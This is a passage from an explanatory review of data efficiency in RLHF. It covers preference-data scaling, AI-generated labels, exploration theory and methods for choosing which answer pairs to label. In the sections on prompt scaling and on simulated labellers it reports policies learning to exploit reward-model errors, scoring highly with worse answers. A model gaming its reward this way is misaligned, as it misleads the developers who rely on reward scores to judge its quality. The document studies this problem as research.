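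The effect of more data also depends on what the test measures. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using readers' votes as labels. With more data, all the models kept getting better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, the largest model kept improving, but the smallest didn't improve on any of the tests. None of the models got better at predicting people's overall preferences between chatbot answers.

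Length explains part of this. Very early in training, the reward models were right about 82 per cent of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 per cent of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Most of the later improvement came from the second group. The models needed only a small dataset to learn that longer is usually better, and they learned the exceptions from the millions of further pairs. A reward model that has learned the exceptions may agree less often with voters who simply like long answers. Adjusting the scores for length and formatting made the largest model look better than the medium one, but the adjusted scores still didn't improve with more data. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question.

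### More prompts, more answers or a larger reward model

A larger dataset can contain more comparisons, more distinct prompts or both. Aouad and colleagues, for example, enlarged their dataset by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. Prompts and comparisons therefore increased together, so it is unclear from their square-root-of-log law which produced the gain.

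Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled as right or wrong, and varied the two numbers separately. For example, 55,000 examples can come from five solutions to every question or from 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. For a given number of examples, the reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking correct solutions to new problems. Solutions to the same problem probably repeat much of the same information, as the many pairs from one InstructGPT ranking do. These labels were not human preferences, but the result suggests that trainers collecting 10,000 comparisons should spread them over many prompts.

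During reinforcement learning, trainers can also sample more answers to each prompt. This takes more computation but no extra labels. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy this way with PPO. The table gives its average score on five tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, which was 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
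|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points. Going from 4 to 16 answers added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the small reward model gave better results, perhaps because the large one fit noise in the preference labels.

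The best size for a reward model seems to depend on the task. A small one was good enough for summaries in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. For stories, Raychev and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter policy kept benefiting from larger judges, up to the 14 billion parameters they tested, at least when the judges didn't reason before judging.

### Why more prompts can fail to help the policy

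Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less well than pretraining. They had more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy. Its scores on reasoning tests rose quickly at first and then hardly at all, although the reward kept climbing. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for one with 200 billion. A larger policy starts out better, so it has less to gain, but they also suspect that errors in the reward model contribute.

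In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem on a larger scale at ByteDance. They added 5 million new prompts to the 1 million they already used for reinforcement learning, but the policy did not improve. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards. The reward model compared each answer with a reference, which was either a known correct answer or the best of several answers from the supervised model. A reward above 0.5 meant the reward model scored the policy's answer higher than the reference. Answers to about 90 per cent of the new prompts got rewards above 0.5, yet many of the highest-scoring answers were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and the new prompts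 gave it more opportunities to use them.

The researchers then kept only the 10 per cent of new prompts with the lowest rewards, where the policy had not yet learned to exploit the reward model. Adding these to the original prompts raised the larger policy's overall score on the harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. The smaller policy's performance fell when they kept 20 or 50 per cent instead.

How long training kept improving test scores depended on the type of reward. When a program checked the answers, scores rose throughout the run. They rose until about step 2,800 when the reward model had a correct answer to compare against, and until about step 2,100 when it had only the supervised model's best answer. This suggests that extra prompts help only as long as the reward is accurate enough to learn from. The experiment added prompts but no new human judgements, so it doesn't show that additional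 human comparisons are harmful.

Trainers can also choose prompts according to what the policy has yet to learn. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, estimates how much a pair of answers to each prompt would change the current policy, and generates pairs only for the prompts that seem most useful. This cut computation to about a third without worsening the results. It saved no human labour, because a reward model chose the better answer in each pair.

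### Small curated sets against large ones

Some of the best evidence on the quality of comparisons comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at the Chinese developer Skywork, gathered millions of preference pairs, many labelled by language models, from more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, clean starting set didn't improve the reward model. When the researchers filtered the pairs and corrected wrong labels, the reward model kept improving as they added more. About 290,000 pairs, or 1.8 per cent of an early 16-million-pair version of the data, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. That last comparison isn't controlled, because the two reward models also differed in their starting models and training.

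A smaller experiment tested what makes human checking useful. The same people checked three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers added each checked set to the starting data.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
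| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so a gain of 0.4 may be chance. The 3.2-point gain is much less likely to be chance. In that condition, annotators had to look up facts and have a language model run any code, so their labels contained information a quick reader would have missed.

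Wang and colleagues' experiments also let us compare small and large sets. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three public datasets, either directly or after training on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. HelpSteer2 is a small set labeled by trained annotators, and UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model. The percentages are accuracies adjusted for length and formatting.

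| Dataset and approximate size | Human votes, without and with Stack Exchange | Flawed answers, without and with Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 | 63.3, 64.9 | 78.9, 86.6 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 63.2, 63.9 | 81.7, 82.9 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 66.2, 66.8 | 83.4, 85.7 |

The 7,000 careful comparisons predicted human votes as well as 100,000 machine-labelled ones did. Adding 15 million Stack Exchange pairs to them produced the best detector of flawed answers in the table, but the combination still couldn't match the 800,000 pairs at predicting votes. Existing votes seem to substitute well for new comparisons when the task is to detect mistakes, but less well when it is to predict which answers people prefer.

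### Asking a language model to compare

If good human labels are expensive, trainers can have a language model write most of them, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They give the model a prompt and two answers and ask which is better. The model's choice can depend on which answer comes first, so Liu and colleagues put the answers in random order. Raychev and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the model chose a different answer each time.

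The instructions given to the labeling model also matter. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained one policy on labels from a basic question and another on labels from detailed instructions that also asked the labeling model to reason first. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59 per cent of the time.

Without special instructions, language models agree with people only moderately well. In 2023, Meta asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 matched 58.6 per cent of labellers' choices about helpfulness, while Meta's own reward model matched 63.2 per cent. On a different test, Liu and colleagues found that the later GPT-4o matched 67.7 per cent of votes from Chatbot Arena, while their 8-billion-parameter reward model matched 77.3 per cent.

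AI labels are far cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates $0.06 for an AI comparison of two summaries and $0.67 for a human one. The gap was much wider in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), where labeling 3,800 TikTok comments as hateful or not cost $316 with people and $4.10 with GPT-5.2. Comparing two answers takes more reading than judging a short comment, so comparisons would cost more with either people or GPT-5.2.

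Because returns diminish so quickly, a much lower price per comparison improves accuracy by only a few points. At the 2023 prices, the money for 10,000 human comparisons buys about 112,000 AI ones, or 3.5 doublings. At 1.1 points per doubling, the larger set makes the reward model about 3.8 points more accurate at predicting the AI's choices. If those choices differ systematically from people's, the mismatch could easily lower accuracy at predicting people's choices by more than 3.8 points. Even at a price 77 times lower, as for the TikTok comments, the gain is only about 6.9 points.

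### Combining human and AI labels

AI labels can still train a good policy. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which RLAIF did about as well as RLHF in human evaluations and beat supervised fine-tuning, even when the labelling model was no larger than the policy. But adding AI labels to human ones may not improve the policy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, people compared a policy trained on both with one trained on human labels alone, and preferred the first 48 per cent of the time.

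Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide the AI. Their procedure has four steps, which they repeated eight times:

1. People carefully label a small set of pairs.
2. A reward model trained on AI labels predicts those human choices, and the software finds its mistakes.
3. For each mistake, the software retrieves eight similar unlabelled pairs. If the reward model was right but only 60 per cent confident, it retrieves four, and if it was 90 per cent confident, one.
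4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Each request includes similar pairs that people have already labelled, and the final label comes from a vote.

In a test of one round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI labels. Reusing human labels as examples therefore gave part of the benefit of collecting many new ones, at almost no extra cost. In the second stage, the researchers extended the method to tens of millions of pairs with no new human labels, using a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs to help decide which labels to trust.

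*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review with the same title as the textbook, treats AI labels as biased substitutes for human ones. It cites recent work proving that, under certain conditions, a small amount of good human data can correct a large number of biased AI labels.

### Human judgement at second hand

One objection to counting AI labels as a saving is that they reuse earlier human work, since language models like GPT-4o learned to judge answers partly from human comparisons.

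Raychev and colleagues' experiment makes this reuse easy to trace. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories labelled by Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 pairs of stories and trained smaller judges on those labels. In each main run, a small judge compared up to about 88,000 pairs of new stories from the policy. No person labelled any of those pairs, but all the verdicts depended on the original votes.

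The small judges did learn something from the votes. Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the large judge on only 60.0 per cent of pairs. Afterwards, a judge that reasoned before answering agreed on 83.2 per cent.

Reuse still saves money for a developer who would otherwise have to pay for new labels. An AI label can also contain information that didn't come from earlier comparisons, because the model can draw on its pretraining or run code. But relabelling can't recover preferences the original voters never expressed. If they rarely judged a certain kind of story, or if readers' tastes have since changed, the small judges can produce 88,000 verdicts and still not supply the missing information.

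## Choosing which answers to compare

Suppose a user asks a model whether a comment about water-rich vegetables is positive or negative. A labeller has no reason to prefer "Positive." or "Positive sentiment.", but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." shows which reading of the comment people accept. Both pairs come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of 200,000 chosen at random. Most developers have drawn their pairs at random, so many of their labels may have been wasted.

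### Two ways to waste a comparison

A comparison teaches little if the two answers are nearly the same, or if the trainer could have predicted the result. One formula covers both cases. Take a reward model that scores an answer by adding up weighted features, like the toy model with relevance and length. The information that a comparison provides about one of the weights is

p(1 − p) × (difference between the answers in that feature)²

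where p is the chance that the labeller picks the first answer. Twice the information means that half as many comparisons give the same precision. The first factor is 0.25 when the result is a toss-up and falls towards zero as the result becomes certain. The second factor is zero when the answers are identical.

The table applies the formula to the weight on relevance, assuming that both weights are really 1 and that the trainer already knows the weight on length.

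| First answer compared with the second | Difference in relevance | Difference in length | Chance that the first wins | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Slightly more relevant | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.20 |
| Clearly more relevant | 3 | 0 | 95% | 0.41 |
| Far more relevant | 10 | 0 | 99.995% | 0.005 |
| More relevant but shorter | 3 | −3 | 50% | 2.25 |

The last pair is by far the most useful because the labeller has to weigh relevance against length. Two random answers from the same model rarely involve such a clear trade-off.

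Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested a rule based on the first factor alone, p(1 − p), in a simulation with 100 items that each had a hidden score. The rule used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing, with scores fitted by the Bradley-Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to do better. The reduction may be smaller for language models, because a reward model can apply what it learns from one pair to every other answer with the same features, whereas each item in the simulation had its own separate score.

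### How many labels the theory asks for

Theorists usually measure how far a trained policy's average reward falls short of the best possible policy's. Their bounds differ in detail, but many have roughly this form:

shortfall ≈ √(C × d / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the effective number of features the trainer has to learn about, and C measures coverage. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. If the number of features doubles, keeping the shortfall the same takes twice as many, which helps explain why a reward model that starts with good features from pretraining needs so few.

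C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a candidate policy to its probability under the model that collects the data. Suppose the best policy gives a certain kind of answer half the time, but the starting model gives it once in 1,000. The ratio is 500, and labellers will hardly ever see that kind of answer. If the trainers instead collect comparisons from a partly trained policy that gives it a quarter of the time, the ratio is 2. With d at 100 and a target shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives 5 million labels in the first case and 20,000 in the second. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratio between those numbers means much.

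Offline training is especially sensitive to coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites a proof that offline DPO needs global coverage, meaning the data must cover any answers a policy might come to favour. RLHF that samples from the policy during training needs only local coverage, meaning the data must cover the answers of policies fairly close to the starting model.

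All these bounds describe the worst case. Some prompts are much easier to learn about than others, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a bound that depends on how hard the particular problem is.

### Answers that the starting model hardly ever gives

Collecting labels on the current policy's answers doesn't help if the policy never produces the best answer. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for a prompt with only two possible answers. They consider online DPO, in which the current policy writes both answers in each pair and then trains on all the choices so far. For some starting models, every policy that this produces can remain at least an eighth of a point short of the best one for

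½ × e^(1/(8β))

rounds, with one label per round. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that is about 260 rounds. At 0.01 it is 134,000, and at 0.005 it is 36 billion. The number explodes because of the reweighting formula. With a weak KL penalty, even an extremely rare answer can be the one that the best policy should give, so a starting model can hide it that much better.

Xie and colleagues add one term to the DPO loss to deal with this. In their method, XPO, the current policy writes one answer and the starting model writes the other. The extra term shifts probability away from the starting model's answers and towards other answers, which labellers then see more often. This follows an old principle in reinforcement learning, optimism in the face of uncertainty. The method in effect assumes that an untested answer is good. The policy improves if that is true, and otherwise the labels soon rule the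 answer out.

With this term, the number of labels needed depends on C for the best data-collecting model that could exist, not for the starting model. If there are two possible answers, a model that gives each half the time has a C of at most 2, however rarely the starting model gives the good one.

The experiments are less impressive than the proof. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while the same training without the extra term scored 27.3 and 24.9. But repeating a run with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 or 4 points. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, also found that existing bonuses of this kind often fail to be optimistic. Contrary to their purpose,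 they steer exploration towards answers that the starting model is already likely to give.

### When one answer almost always wins

Another weakness of XPO's guarantee is that the number of labels it requires grows at least as fast as e^(4R), where R is the range of the rewards, so each additional point of range multiplies the number by about 55. Xie and colleagues regarded exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace it to comparisons with predictable results.

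Estimating the gap between two answers' scores with a standard error of half a point takes about 4 / (p(1 − p)) comparisons, where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer.

| True gap in score | Chance that the better answer wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 3 | 95% | 89 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

Large score gaps are common when a question has a single correct answer. If a good answer scores 10 points above the starting model's usual attempt and an excellent one scores 11, both beat that attempt almost every time, so even thousands of comparisons with it wouldn't show which is better. When the two are compared directly, the excellent answer wins 73 per cent of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough to show that it is better.

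XPO takes one of the two answers from the starting model because Xie and colleagues found that training can fail to explore when the current policy writes both. The drawback is that an improving policy soon wins every comparison.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids both problems by training in stages. In each stage, a fixed opponent writes one answer in every pair, and the policy learns to beat it, with a bonus for answers that might win more often. That policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. Each stage only has to improve on its opponent by a constant amount, so training takes about R stages, and by the end the opponent is good enough for the comparisons to be informative.

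The number of labels now grows in proportion to d × R⁷ instead of exponentially with R. If R is 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while e^(4R) is about 485 million. Both bounds leave out constants, so they show how the number of labels grows but don't predict how many a real run would need.

Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on simulated preferences. After three rounds, SE-POPO's win rate on new prompts was 73.3 per cent, barely above the 73.0 for XPO and 72.4 for DPO repeated on fresh answers. A separate test of where the second answer should come from fits the theory better. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate rose from 87.0 to 91.2 per cent when the current policy wrote both answers, but only from 86.8 to 89.4 when the starting model wrote one of them.

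### Anthropic's weekly collection

Developers were asking labellers to compare the current model's answers before most of this theory existed. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic did this with a 52-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers chatted with the model about anything they liked and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn.

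The first 44,000 of these comparisons came from the initial model. Another 52,000 came from the same model with best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 samples, so that labellers saw better replies. The last 22,000 came from RLHF-trained policies, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks.

They did this because their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where there were few training examples. After each round, the researchers trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, then trained a new policy.

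To check whether the benefit came just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from the initial model, while the second's included about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment shows that comparisons between better replies are more useful, but it doesn't show how much the weekly updates added, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling.

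Better replies were also harder to judge. The final reward model correctly predicted 74 per cent of choices between the initial model's replies, 70 per cent between replies selected by best-of-n sampling and 67 per cent between the RLHF policies' replies. A developer who judged datasets by this accuracy would have picked the first, which was the least useful. Part of the drop in accuracy may be noise from labellers who found it difficult to choose between similarly good replies.

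Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the two answers in a pair become more alike and more comparisons are wasted. Bai and colleagues worried about this, and partly addressed it by letting crowdworkers chat with several versions of the policy at once.

### Google DeepMind's algorithm, step by step

Asghari and colleagues update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Their policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The reward model starts from the same network and has a main output layer, or head, that gives the usual score. It also has 100 small extra heads that each give their own score. For each batch:

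1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For every pair, each of the 100 extra heads predicts the chance that a labeller would choose the first answer.
3. For each prompt, the software picks the pair on which these predictions vary most and sends it for judgement.
4. The main head and the network beneath it train on the 64 new choices. Each extra head then trains on them separately, while the network beneath stays fixed.
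5. The policy trains on the judged pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. It then trains on answers to another 64 prompts, which only the reward model scores.

The extra heads would be no use if they all learned the same thing, so each one adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed random network. The random networks make the heads' outputs differ on unfamiliar answers, and training brings the outputs closer together where there are enough labels. Together, the extra heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

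The following predictions, from four imaginary heads, show why the software looks at the variance.

| Pair | Predicted chances that the first answer wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in different words | 50%, 51%, 49%, 50% | 0.00005 |
| Obvious winner | 97%, 98%, 96%, 99% | 0.0001 |
| Result not yet known | 10%, 90%, 30%, 80% | 0.11 |

A rule based on p(1 − p) would rate the first and third pairs about equally, because both sets of predictions average close to 50 per cent. The variance of the predictions distinguishes the two pairs. It is also low when the heads have learned that people are evenly divided on a matter of taste, so the software doesn't keep collecting comparisons about it.

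In 2017, Christiano and colleagues were already asking for comparisons where the predictions of a few separate reward models disagreed, although this made results worse on some tasks. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) used extra heads much like these to choose pairs and needed far fewer pairs than random selection did, but it left the language model unchanged.

### The affirmative nudge

In the policy update, the signal for answer A, when paired with answer B, is

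predicted chance that A beats B − ½ + ε

Suppose the reward model gives A a 70 per cent chance of being preferred to B. Without ε, the update raises A's probability and lowers B's, each with a strength of 0.2. If ε is, say, 0.05, the strengths become 0.25 for A and 0.15 for B. Asghari and colleagues call ε an "affirmative nudge".

They added the nudge because online training tended to improve the policy for a while and then ruin it. Reverting to an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge.

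The paper doesn't explain why such a small change works. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference on average if the answers are a fair sample from the policy, which is why trainers can subtract a baseline. But when the policy writes answers for comparison, the software draws each token from only the five most probable ones, so the sample isn't fair. The constant may therefore move probability from thousands of unlikely tokens to the likely ones, which would keep the policy's text from becoming incoherent.

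The method also has a KL penalty, but the penalty measures distance from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from the starting model.

### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari and colleagues compared their algorithm with offline RLHF, which collected all its comparisons from the starting model's answers before training. They measured how often each trained policy beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their algorithm did as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000. If each comparison took two minutes, labelling time would fall from about 6,700 hours to less than 670.

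They also tested two intermediate methods. One retrained both models after every 25,600 comparisons, much as Anthropic had done. The other updated them after every batch but chose pairs at random. Both did better than offline RLHF but not as well as the full algorithm. The full algorithm therefore needs fewer comparisons partly because it asks about the current policy's answers and partly because it selects pairs deliberately. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods that selected their comparisons had reduced the number needed by a factor of 2 to 5, on a narrower range of prompts.

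The comparison keeps the number of labels equal but not the amount of computation. For each prompt, the online methods generate 16 answers and train the policy on the best and worst, while the offline method trains it on a random pair. Offline training might therefore achieve some of the tenfold saving if it also generated more answers for each prompt.

### A simulator in place of labellers

A reward model simulated the choices between these answers, rather than people. Google had trained it on real human feedback, and it was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the 9-billion-parameter policy. For each pair, the simulator scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the scores into a probability, and drew a choice at random using that probability. The choices were therefore noisy, as human choices are, but they all followed one fixed set of scores. This meant the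 simulation had no groups with opposing preferences, circular preferences or labellers who changed their minds.

The simulator also calculated the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would appear to improve. A method that gets more out of each label might also find those mistakes sooner. In the over-optimisation experiments, a separate gold model could reveal when the learned reward had gone wrong, but here there was no outside check on the simulator. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, considers the saving solid within the simulation but is less sure that it would hold with real annotators or stronger base models.

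The extra heads all use the same underlying network, so, like the ensembles of reward models, they can make the same mistake. They then agree with each other, so the software has no signal that a labeller should check that comparison.

Using real people would also slow the algorithm down. It needs the choices from one batch before it can generate the next, so 20,000 comparisons take about 312 rounds. If labellers took an hour to finish each round, the run would take 13 days of round-the-clock work. When comparisons are collected offline, labellers can do them all at the same time.

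### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The paper also projects that the algorithm would match a billion offline labels with a million of its own, a 1,000-fold saving. The researchers reached this figure by fitting the following curve to each method's win rates and extending it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the win rate reaches 50 per cent, and b is how fast the share of losses shrinks as labels are added. If b is 0.2, for example, ten times as many labels reduce the share of losses by 37 per cent.

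The projection depends heavily on b. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and if it were 2.5 times as large, about 3,500-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels, where the measurements end, to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many.

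The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100 per cent with enough labels. Offline RLHF may well level off sooner, because labellers never see the kinds of answers only a trained policy would write. In that case no number of offline labels would match the new algorithm, and a ratio of label counts would be meaningless. If the new algorithm levelled off first, the saving would stop growing.

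Other researchers can't easily check these results. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce them. The prompts come from an internal Google collection, and the paper doesn't give the size of the nudge. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The paper reports only win rates, which don't show whether the policy became more capable. In one of its examples, the offline policy gets a problem about walking speeds wrong and the new policy gives the correct answer, 50 kilometres, but one chosen example can't show a general improvement in mathematics.

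### Evidence for random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting pairs over choosing them at random. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and used other models to make the comparisons. One version chose its pairs at random. The other chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were least certain, and then the pairs with the largest gap between DPO's implied scores. This selection made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long, but it didn't consistently raise the win rate. The researchers suggest that the current policy's answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random pair to be informative.

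That explanation fits the idea that a good base model needs little steering. But the selection rule Oh and colleagues tested is almost the reverse of DeepMind's. It picks pairs with a large gap in implied scores, which the policy already ranks confidently, so the label will often confirm what the policy has learned. The experiment also used no separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results without one. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this rule than against choosing pairs in general. Oh and colleagues list the use of a single rule as a limitation.

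Choosing pairs did make some fragile runs more stable. With one of the judges, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless using random pairs lowered its accuracy on standard tests by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs collapsed. When the model trained on chosen pairs instead, its accuracy stayed about the same.

They also found that when a weak model both made the comparisons and measured the win rate, policies often won more than 90 per cent of the time while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a far stronger judge, but a win rate can't reveal this kind of damage when it comes from the same model as the training labels.

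### Which pairs suit which purpose

Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality can still make sense when the aim is to train a policy directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several ways of choosing pairs and introduced two, DRTS and DeltaUCB, that look for a clear difference in quality between the answers, an approach called delta learning. Both produced strong results with fewer annotations across different prompt sets and training algorithms. A reward model learns little new from a pair with an obvious winner, but DPO may still use it to move the policy towards the good answer and away from the bad one.

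Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, pair the answer that currently looks best with a rival. They score each possible rival on its strength, which helps to identify the best answer, and on how uncertain the result of the comparison is, which helps the reward model learn about new kinds of answer. On a standard mathematical test problem with two variables, weighting the two criteria equally required the fewest comparisons. They also tried the method on language, but only with a 70-million-parameter model.

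More tests are appearing, though they still avoid the cost of human labellers. *AERO* (November 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide what to label, and compares this with three other online methods given the same number of labels. A reward model supplies both the labels and the win rates.

Even a perfect rule for choosing pairs can't correct a mistake that all the labellers share, but trainers can also choose whom to ask. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that send questions to the labellers whose expertise should be most useful, and one that chooses the conversation and the labeller together. Trainers could then send a pair of long proofs to a mathematician and a pair of birthday greetings to anyone.
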